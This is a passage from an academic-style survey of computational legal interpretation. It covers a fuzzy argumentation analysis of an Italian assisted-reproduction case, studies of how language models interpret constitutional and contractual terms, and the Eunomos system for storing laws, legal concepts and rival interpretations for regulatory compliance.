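The case study asks whether a couple can use assisted reproduction if they are able to conceive but carry a serious genetic disease. Medical techniques could detect the disease in advance. The ministry's guidelines defined sterility as failure to conceive after 12 to 24 months, which excludes the couple on a literal reading. However, another statute, Act 194/1978, allowed abortion when a serious abnormality in the fetus put the woman's health at risk. Da Costa Pereira and colleagues write the dispute as four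 rules:

- r1: a couple that is not sterile, and can give a child a reasonable life expectancy, may not use the techniques.
- r2: if a couple has access to the techniques, a serious genetic disease and psychological well-being, the law has solved its reproductive problems.
- r3: if a couple has a serious genetic disease and the law has not solved its reproductive problems, it cannot give a child a reasonable life expectancy.
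- r4: a couple that can generate children is not sterile.

These rules, which are separate from the park rules with the same labels, produce three arguments. Argument 1 uses r3 to conclude that the couple cannot give a child a reasonable life expectancy, which attacks a premise of argument 2. Argument 2 uses r4 and r1 to conclude that the couple may not use the techniques, which attacks a premise of argument 3. Argument 3 uses r2 to conclude that the law has solved the couple's problems, which attacks a premise of argument 1. If all three were equally strong and could only be accepted or rejected, this circle would leave them all undecided.

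Only two concepts in the case are graded. The couple shares four features with a standard fertile couple and differs in six, so it belongs to "can generate children" to degree 4/10 = 0.4. It shares four features with the prototype of psychological well-being and differs in sixteen, so it belongs to that concept to degree 4/20 = 0.2. Argument 1 contains no graded concept, so its strength is 1. Arguments 2 and 3 have strengths of 0.4 and 0.2.

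| | Start | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Argument 1 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.85 | 0.825 | 0.8125 | 0.8 |
| Argument 2 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.1625 | 0.2 |
| Argument 3 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

The argument for refusing access therefore ends with an acceptability of only 0.2, because a much more acceptable argument attacks it. Grading breaks the deadlock without anyone having to rank the canons, which is an advantage over a yes-or-no definition. The grades also show how close the case was.

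The case answers the legal question less well. No argument concludes that the couple *may* use the techniques. Argument 3 takes access as a premise, and it too is accepted to degree 0.2. The model is supposed to identify the most plausible purpose of the Act, but it produces a tie. Da Costa Pereira and colleagues associate r1 and r4 with preventing eugenics and r2 with the health of mother and child, so each purpose has one argument, accepted to degree 0.2. The winning argument uses only r3, to which they assign no purpose.

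The example also seems to violate the model's rule about defeat. Argument 3 has strength 0.2 and attacks a true premise, which has a value of 1, so by the definition it is too weak to defeat argument 1. Argument 2 is too weak to defeat argument 3 for the same reason. If only argument 1's attack succeeds, the values become 1, 0 and 0.2, which would break the tie in favour of health.

### Where the degrees come from

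Da Costa Pereira and colleagues suppose that there are four shared features and sixteen differences in the case, without saying what most of them are. Counting them differently could change the result. If an analyst merged the sixteen differences in well-being into four broader ones, the degree would rise from 0.2 to 0.5. The paper's formula would then lower argument 1 to 0.5 and raise the argument for refusing access to 0.4. It's odd that a couple closer to the model of psychological well-being should have a weaker case. The degree of fertility could be anything from 0.2 to 1 without affecting the published result, although fertility was the disputed concept.

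Marek Sergot, who had worked on the British Nationality Act program, and Trevor Bench-Capon raised objections of this kind in 1988. They doubted that it means anything to call a statement "0.342 true", and they thought the membership functions were hard to determine and the rules for combining degrees arbitrary. Da Costa Pereira and colleagues reply that the degrees serve to rank cases, so the exact values don't matter, and that taking the minimum or maximum of degrees introduces no new values. But they describe argument 1 as four times as plausible as the others, which a ranking alone can't justify. The acceptance formula also requires more than a ranking, because it subtracts degrees from 1. They concede that membership functions might appear arbitrary and that guidelines should limit the discretion of whoever defines them.

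They have a better answer to the objection that courts must say yes or no. Engineers who use fuzzy logic to control a machine also need one exact setting, but they convert the degrees into a decision only at the end, so that imprecision in the inputs stays visible until then. A criminal court might likewise want to know how doubtful a classification is before it convicts. However, the case study doesn't convert its degrees into a decision, and it gives no threshold for granting or refusing access.

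### Language models as interpreters

A language model can choose a reading without anyone writing rules, prototypes or rankings for it, but the choice is then harder to see. Coan and Surden (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Constitutional Interpretation*, demonstrated this with the Third Amendment to the US Constitution, under which no soldier shall "in time of peace be quartered in any house" without the owner's consent. They asked two models from 2024 whether the amendment barred the governor of Colorado from moving into their house without permission.

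GPT-4o answered no, because a governor is not a soldier, but said other laws would probably prevent it. Claude 3 Opus answered yes, because the amendment "has been interpreted to apply to any agent of the government", but named no decision that had interpreted it that way. Coan and Surden describe the first answer as following the literal meaning of "soldier" and the second as following the amendment's purpose of protecting homes from the government. This is the conflict between Tom and the park guardian, but neither model mentioned the rival canon or gave a reason for preferring its own.

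Coan and Surden also asked GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus the questions from two Supreme Court cases, on abortion and affirmative action. The models largely agreed with each other, but their answers varied with the prompt, and both reversed their answers in every case when given standard counterarguments. An argumentation system may also change its conclusion when someone adds an argument, but it does so because the new argument defeats an old one under rules that anyone can inspect.

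The wording of a question can affect a model's answer even when nobody adds an argument. Judge Kevin Newsom, of a US federal appeals court, had asked chatbots for the ordinary meaning of "landscaping" and "physically restrained". In *Prompting from the bench*, Purushothama, Min and colleagues (2025) tested this practice on 138 insurance disputes, each with nine versions of the question, such as "yes or no?" and "no or yes?". They used 14 open-weight models and GPT-4. Small changes of format could produce very different conclusions, and the models' answers correlated at best moderately with those of 1,338 human participants. The study covered contracts and used older models, so its figures are weak evidence of how a model of late 2026 would read a statute.

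Newer models can at least set out the alternatives when asked. Janeček and Sartor asked ChatGPT 5.2 Thinking how to interpret "vehicle" in "No vehicles in the park". It replied that the answer depended on the problem the rule was meant to prevent. It said bicycles were probably included if the aim was to protect pedestrians, but less likely to be if the aim was to limit noise or emissions. These are the two versions of Mary's case. The chatbot inferred a reading from each purpose without definitions like T or T′, but the user still had to find out the rule's actual purpose.

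Most tests from 2026 measure related skills. On Vals AI's *LegalBench* (2026), a broad set of legal reasoning tasks, Claude Fable 5 led in October with 88.56%. In *Classifying Interpretive Canons at the Sentence Level*, Ringe (2026) asked four models to identify which canons the German Federal Constitutional Court used in its decisions. Their mean F1 scores, which penalise both missed canons and false alarms, ranged from 70.4 to 79.2 out of 100. Arguments from wording were usually the easiest to recognise, and arguments from a provision's place in the legal system the hardest. A model that does this well could supply an argumentation system with arguments, but recognising a court's argument is easier than deciding whether it should prevail.

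A Thai study comes closer to testing how models choose. In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026), three trained examiners and 26 models graded the same 15 bar-exam answers. Where the grading rules left a point of interpretation open, the examiners split two to one between coherent readings, while 22 of the models landed in or near the majority's range. A grade from one of those 22 models would have been defensible, but it would not have shown that a trained examiner read the rules differently. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026) warns of this effect in court, where a model's single answer can push aside the rival readings that the dispute is about.

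## How Eunomos stores laws and their interpretations

Eunomos is a web-based system for managing laws and legal knowledge that leaves people to choose between rival readings of a law and lets them record their choice. It began in a research project called ICT4Law. *Eunomos, a legal document and knowledge management system for the Web* (Boella, Di Caro and colleagues, 2016) describes it most fully. The version described there held about 70,000 Italian national laws. Humphreys (2016), in *Populating Legal Ontologies Using Information Extraction Based on Semantic Role Labeling*, gives the same figure and calls that version a demo.

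Van der Torre, at the University of Luxembourg, co-wrote the main papers on the system and co-supervised Humphreys's doctoral thesis with Boella. The software came from Turin. Nomotika, a spin-off of the University of Turin, sold Menslegis, a compliance service for Italian banks that ran on Eunomos. Four of the six people who wrote the 2016 article were partners in Nomotika, but van der Torre was not. *Populating Legal Ontologies using Semantic Role Labeling* (Humphreys, Boella and colleagues, 2020) still lists the firm as an affiliation of three authors. It is unclear whether anyone sells Menslegis today.

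### One law's route into the database

Eunomos uses web spiders, programs that visit official portals every day and download new laws. In 2016 they covered the national portal Normattiva, a portal of the Piedmont region and one with regulations from the Ministry of Economy. If a law is missing, someone can enter it by hand. Boella and colleagues illustrate their data format with a law whose first article replaces article 1 of the Italian bankruptcy law, a royal decree of 16 March 1942.

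Another program converts the plain text into XML, a format that labels each part of a document, such as an article, a paragraph or a cross-reference. Every law gets a unique identifier made up of the issuing authority, the type of act, the date and the number. A suffix identifies the article, so a link can go straight to article 1 of the 1942 decree.

The software then looks for cross-references and works out whether each one only mentions the older law or changes it. This is difficult with verbs like the Italian *sopprimere* ("to suppress"), which usually means that a provision is abolished, but "suppressed by article Y" usually means that article Y replaces it. Eunomos therefore has a default rule for abolition and a higher-priority rule for replacement. These rules are about Italian grammar, but they are related in the same way as a general rule and its stronger exception in defeasible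 logic.

Boella and colleagues tested this component on 2,306 amending provisions that legal experts in Bologna had labelled by hand. Its precision was 98.56%, so almost every change it reported was correct. Its recall was 86.60%, so it missed or misreported about 300 changes. An earlier system had 83.0% precision and 71.7% recall on the same provisions. For a compliance officer, a missed amendment is probably worse than a wrongly reported one, because the old text still looks current.

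The software cannot detect some amendments because the text doesn't state them. Under Italian law, a later norm prevails over an earlier one on the same subject even if it never mentions the earlier norm. A knowledge engineer, one of the people who maintain the database, has to notice the conflict and insert the link. This requires legal judgement, because whether two norms conflict is a question of interpretation that a court may later answer differently.

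### Similar laws, subjects and alerts

To help the engineer find such conflicts, Eunomos lists the laws whose wording is most similar. It represents each text as a list of word weights, and a word weighs more if it is frequent in that text but rare in the rest of the database. The similarity of texts *a* and *b* is the cosine of the angle between their lists:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|).

The result is 1 if the two texts have the same words in the same proportions and 0 if they share none. The software cuts the ranked list at the largest drop between neighbouring scores. If the scores were 0.82, 0.79, 0.41 and 0.38, it would keep the first two laws. In the 2016 tests, this was more accurate than always keeping a fixed number of laws. The method works less well for laws that cover several unrelated subjects, and such laws are common in Italy.

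Eunomos therefore also sorts individual articles by subject. It uses a support vector machine, a statistical method that learns boundaries between categories from labelled examples, in this case 156 texts in 15 categories, most of them about safety at work. Accuracy was 92.72% on the five largest categories and 78.00% on fourteen (the fifteenth, which had no specific topic, was left out). In the five-category test, two categories made up 81 of the 110 texts. These are small tests of older technology, so they are weak evidence of how well the software would sort 70,000 laws on every subject.

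The engineer confirms or corrects the suggested subject, and Eunomos can then alert users who follow that subject. It can also alert them as soon as a new law arrives, if the law cites or closely resembles an article in their field. Users of the bankruptcy law can read the original text or, where available, a consolidated version with the amendments inserted. The consolidated text usually has no legal force of its own, because parliament has not formally approved it.

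### Terms, concepts and dates

A reader who has found the right article still has to work out what its words mean. In *Eunomos, a legal document and knowledge management system for regulatory compliance*, Boella, Humphreys and colleagues thought that businesses made little use of legal ontologies partly because general-purpose ones didn't capture the variety of definitions and interpretations. Eunomos has a simpler ontology, based on the Legal Taxonomy Syllabus, an earlier tool for comparing legal terms across Europe.

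This ontology stores terms separately from concepts. "Contract" is one term, but it means a bargain in common law and an agreement in civil law, so it points to two concepts. Several terms can also point to the same concept. To create a concept, the engineer starts from the passage that defines it. The software links the concept to that passage and searches the database for other occurrences. The engineer adds the language, jurisdiction, date and a description in plain words. A notes field holds court decisions and scholars' interpretations.

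The concepts form a tree. In Boella and colleagues' example, trolleybuses and motorcycles come under "vehicle". The park rule r0, under which a bike counts as a vehicle, would add another link to this tree. Humphreys explains that a search for the duties of sellers also finds those of traders, a broader concept higher up. Similarly, a search for duties about bikes would return every norm about vehicles, including compulsory insurance. The 2010 model has the same problem with r5′, but in Eunomos it only makes the list of results longer, and the user can ignore the irrelevant ones. An engineer could also create separate concepts of "vehicle" for traffic law and park by-laws.

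When new legislation changes a definition, a dated "replaced by" relation connects the old concept to the new one. In Humphreys's example, a new EU concept of "consumer" replaced the old one on 23 September 2002. The narrower concept "final consumer" belonged under the old one, and the software automatically placed it under the new one too. If such a link no longer fits, someone has to remove it by hand. Ordinary searches show only current concepts, but a user can enter a past date to see the ontology as it stood then.

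This is an advantage over the undated rules of the 2010 model, because Mary could look up the definition of "vehicle" that applied on the day she cycled into the park. However, Boella and colleagues describe the relation only for changes made by legislation. If a court gives an unchanged definition a new meaning, as Mary's judge does, the decision would most naturally go in the notes field, only as text.

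### Duties without formal rules

Banks and insurers also need to know what they have to do. In Italy, Boella and colleagues explain, Legislative Decree 231/01 governs their compliance duties and refers constantly to the penal code, the civil code and other laws. Eunomos was extended for these users with entries called prescriptions. Humphreys lists eight fields, which an engineer might fill in for the park ban like this:

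| Field | Possible entry |
|---|---|
| Deontic clause (type of norm) | prohibition |
| Active role (who must comply) | anyone with a vehicle |
| Passive role (who benefits) | other visitors to the park |
| Description | do not take a vehicle into the park |
| Norm identifier | link to the article of the by-law |
| Violation | breach of the by-law |
| Sanction | fine |
| Notes | a court held that a bike is not a vehicle here |

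The roles are concepts in the ontology. A bank can ask for every duty of a "responsible" person and get those of directors and chief executives. The Eunomos team drew on a model of social roles that Boella and van der Torre published in 2007 for this part of the system.

A computer can use r2 to prove that Mary must keep her bike out of the park, but it can't do this with a prescription, because the prescription's description is a sentence for a person to read. The ontology has a "purpose" relation, which links a concept to the legal principle behind it, much as the function G links a norm to its goal. But Eunomos has no mechanism for revising a definition to suit that purpose.

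Boella and colleagues left formal rules out of Eunomos because they considered such rules too complicated for the available knowledge engineers. They contrast Eunomos with the project they thought closest to it, in which Monica Palmirani and co-workers wrote rules in defeasible logic and connected them to the text. Boella and van der Torre helped create both Eunomos and the 2010 logic, which Eunomos does not use.

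This was probably the right decision for a commercial product. A reader can check a doubtful note against the linked article, while a mistake in a formal rule produces a wrong answer that looks proven. But without formal rules, Eunomos cannot determine whether Mary broke the ban or detect that two notes contradict each other.

In 2016 the team planned to add logic to Eunomos by automatically translating the text of laws into formulas of input/output logic, which van der Torre and David Makinson had introduced in 2000. The 2020 paper by Humphreys and colleagues describes a more modest step, a program that extracts norms from legislation and stores them as structured entries for systems such as Eunomos.

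### Two readings of a record-keeping duty

Notes are enough for a firm that only wants to collect interpretations, but not for one that has to choose between them. *Managing legal interpretation in regulatory compliance* (Boella, Janssen and colleagues, 2013) extended Eunomos to handle alternative interpretations and connected it with systems for managing business processes. Van der Torre, one of its five authors, also co-wrote a later chapter with a worked example, *Integrating Legal-URN and Eunomos* (Boella, Colombo Tosatto and colleagues, 2014).

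The example comes from the EU's Markets in Financial Instruments Directive of 2004. Article 13(6) obliges an investment firm to keep records of all its services and transactions, so that the authorities can monitor whether it complies. The question is whether investment advice counts as a service. The Committee of European Securities Regulators proposed that it should, and consumer groups approved. A European association of savings banks objected that firms give advice through many channels, which makes records hard to compile. It added that firms already keep on file any agreement that governs their relationship with a client.

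As in Mary's case, the dispute is about whether one thing counts as another. An interpretation based on purpose includes advice, because the authorities cannot monitor what nobody records, but a literal interpretation can leave it out. In Eunomos, each interpretation has its own prescription under the general duty, and a relation called "alternative" connects the two prescriptions. The firm then marks each interpretation as a candidate or a non-candidate. If more than one candidate remains, the firm needs to consult legal and business experts.

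According to Boella and colleagues, a reading is a non-candidate if the company has decided that it is unlikely, undesirable or irrelevant. A reading is unlikely if courts and regulators will probably reject it, but it may be undesirable just because it would be expensive to follow. Since the label covers both, it doesn't show whether a bank dismissed the regulators' reading on legal or commercial grounds.

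The 2014 chapter also proposes joining Eunomos to Legal-URN to compare the consequences of each reading. Legal-URN, named after the User Requirements Notation, represents a company's goals and processes in the same notation as its legal duties. It treats rival interpretations as alternative ways of meeting a legal goal. The software scores how well tasks are carried out, then uses those scores to rate how well the goals of the company and of the law are met. A bank could then estimate how recording all its advice would affect its other goals before choosing a reading.

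Legal-URN had already been tested on four Ontario healthcare regulations and the processes of a research hospital. Boella and colleagues only proposed combining it with Eunomos. After a preliminary investigation, they thought this was feasible, though both systems would need changes. In *Impact of Legal Interpretation in Business Process Compliance*, Ghanavati and Hulstijn (2015) later used two cases to show how Legal-URN can help a firm compare interpretations.

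### Whose reading counts

The combined system would have a "stakeholder" field for the source of each reading, such as legislation, case law, a ministerial decree, a legal scholar, an industry body or a regulator. Without it, a court's reading and a trade association's would look equal. Boella and colleagues note that the authority of these sources varies between jurisdictions and areas of law. They don't rank the sources, so the compliance officer can see whose reading it is but still has to decide how much weight to give it.

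The knowledge engineer also has some influence, by choosing which decisions to put in the notes and how to express a duty in plain language, though nothing the engineer writes binds a court. Several clients can share one database, which the 2016 article presents as a safeguard because more users will notice more errors. Sharing could also spread an error. If five banks rely on the same mistaken note, their agreement may look like independent support for it.

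For a company, the most important other reader of a norm is often the external auditor. The company interprets the norm when it designs its processes, and the auditor interprets it again when assessing them, so the company needs to be able to show what it decided and why. *Managing legal interpretation in regulatory compliance* proposes a workflow that involves different people in the company in this decision. *Towards Legal Knowledge Management Systems for Regulatory Compliance* (2012) adds that a legal knowledge management system should produce an audit trail that is legally acceptable as evidence.

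### Deciding how to comply

Mary's judge assesses what has already happened, but a compliance officer has to decide what the firm should do next. Ceci and Bianculli argue in *Beyond the Digital Judge* that these tasks involve different kinds of reasoning and that research on legal reasoning has concentrated on the judge's.

Their simplest example is a bus passenger. If the fine for travelling without a ticket is €10 and the chance of being caught is 10%, the expected cost of not paying is €1. A passenger who cares only about money will therefore buy a ticket only if it costs less than that. A bank could compare the cost of recording its advice with the likely penalty in the same way. The 2014 chapter already included the possibility that an organisation may aim for minimum compliance and accept the penalty.

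Ceci and Bianculli also discuss a doctor who helps consenting patients to die, in a country where this is a crime unless the sole purpose is to reduce pain. Courts acquit the doctor several times, but convict after the doctor personally gives a lethal injection and admits it in public. The defence is that the doctor only wanted to relieve suffering, so the exception applies. Ceci and Bianculli think the doctor acted on personal values and was not deterred by the risk of punishment. They argue that people in this position often decide what to do first and then adopt an interpretation of the law that allows it.

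To represent such choices, they suggest value-based argumentation, in which a ranking of values determines which of two conflicting arguments prevails. The same value may support different conclusions before and after the act. Personal freedom is a reason for a court to treat the doctor's act as lawful, but it is also a reason for the doctor, who might go to prison, not to do it. A program that had learned only from arguments made in court would miss the doctor's reason.

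Ceci and Bianculli support their account with earlier research and two anonymised cases, and they did not study how compliance officers decide. But the dispute about investment advice fits their account fairly well. The savings banks' first objection was that the records would be hard to keep, which has no bearing on what "service" means. If firms often reason like this, the interpretations they mark as candidates will tend to be the ones that suit them.

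The judge in the 2010 model also adjusts a definition to reach a result, but the result must serve the norm's goal. A bank that excludes advice from "service" to save paperwork is serving its own goal. Eunomos would store the bank's reading in the same form as a reading based on the directive's purpose.
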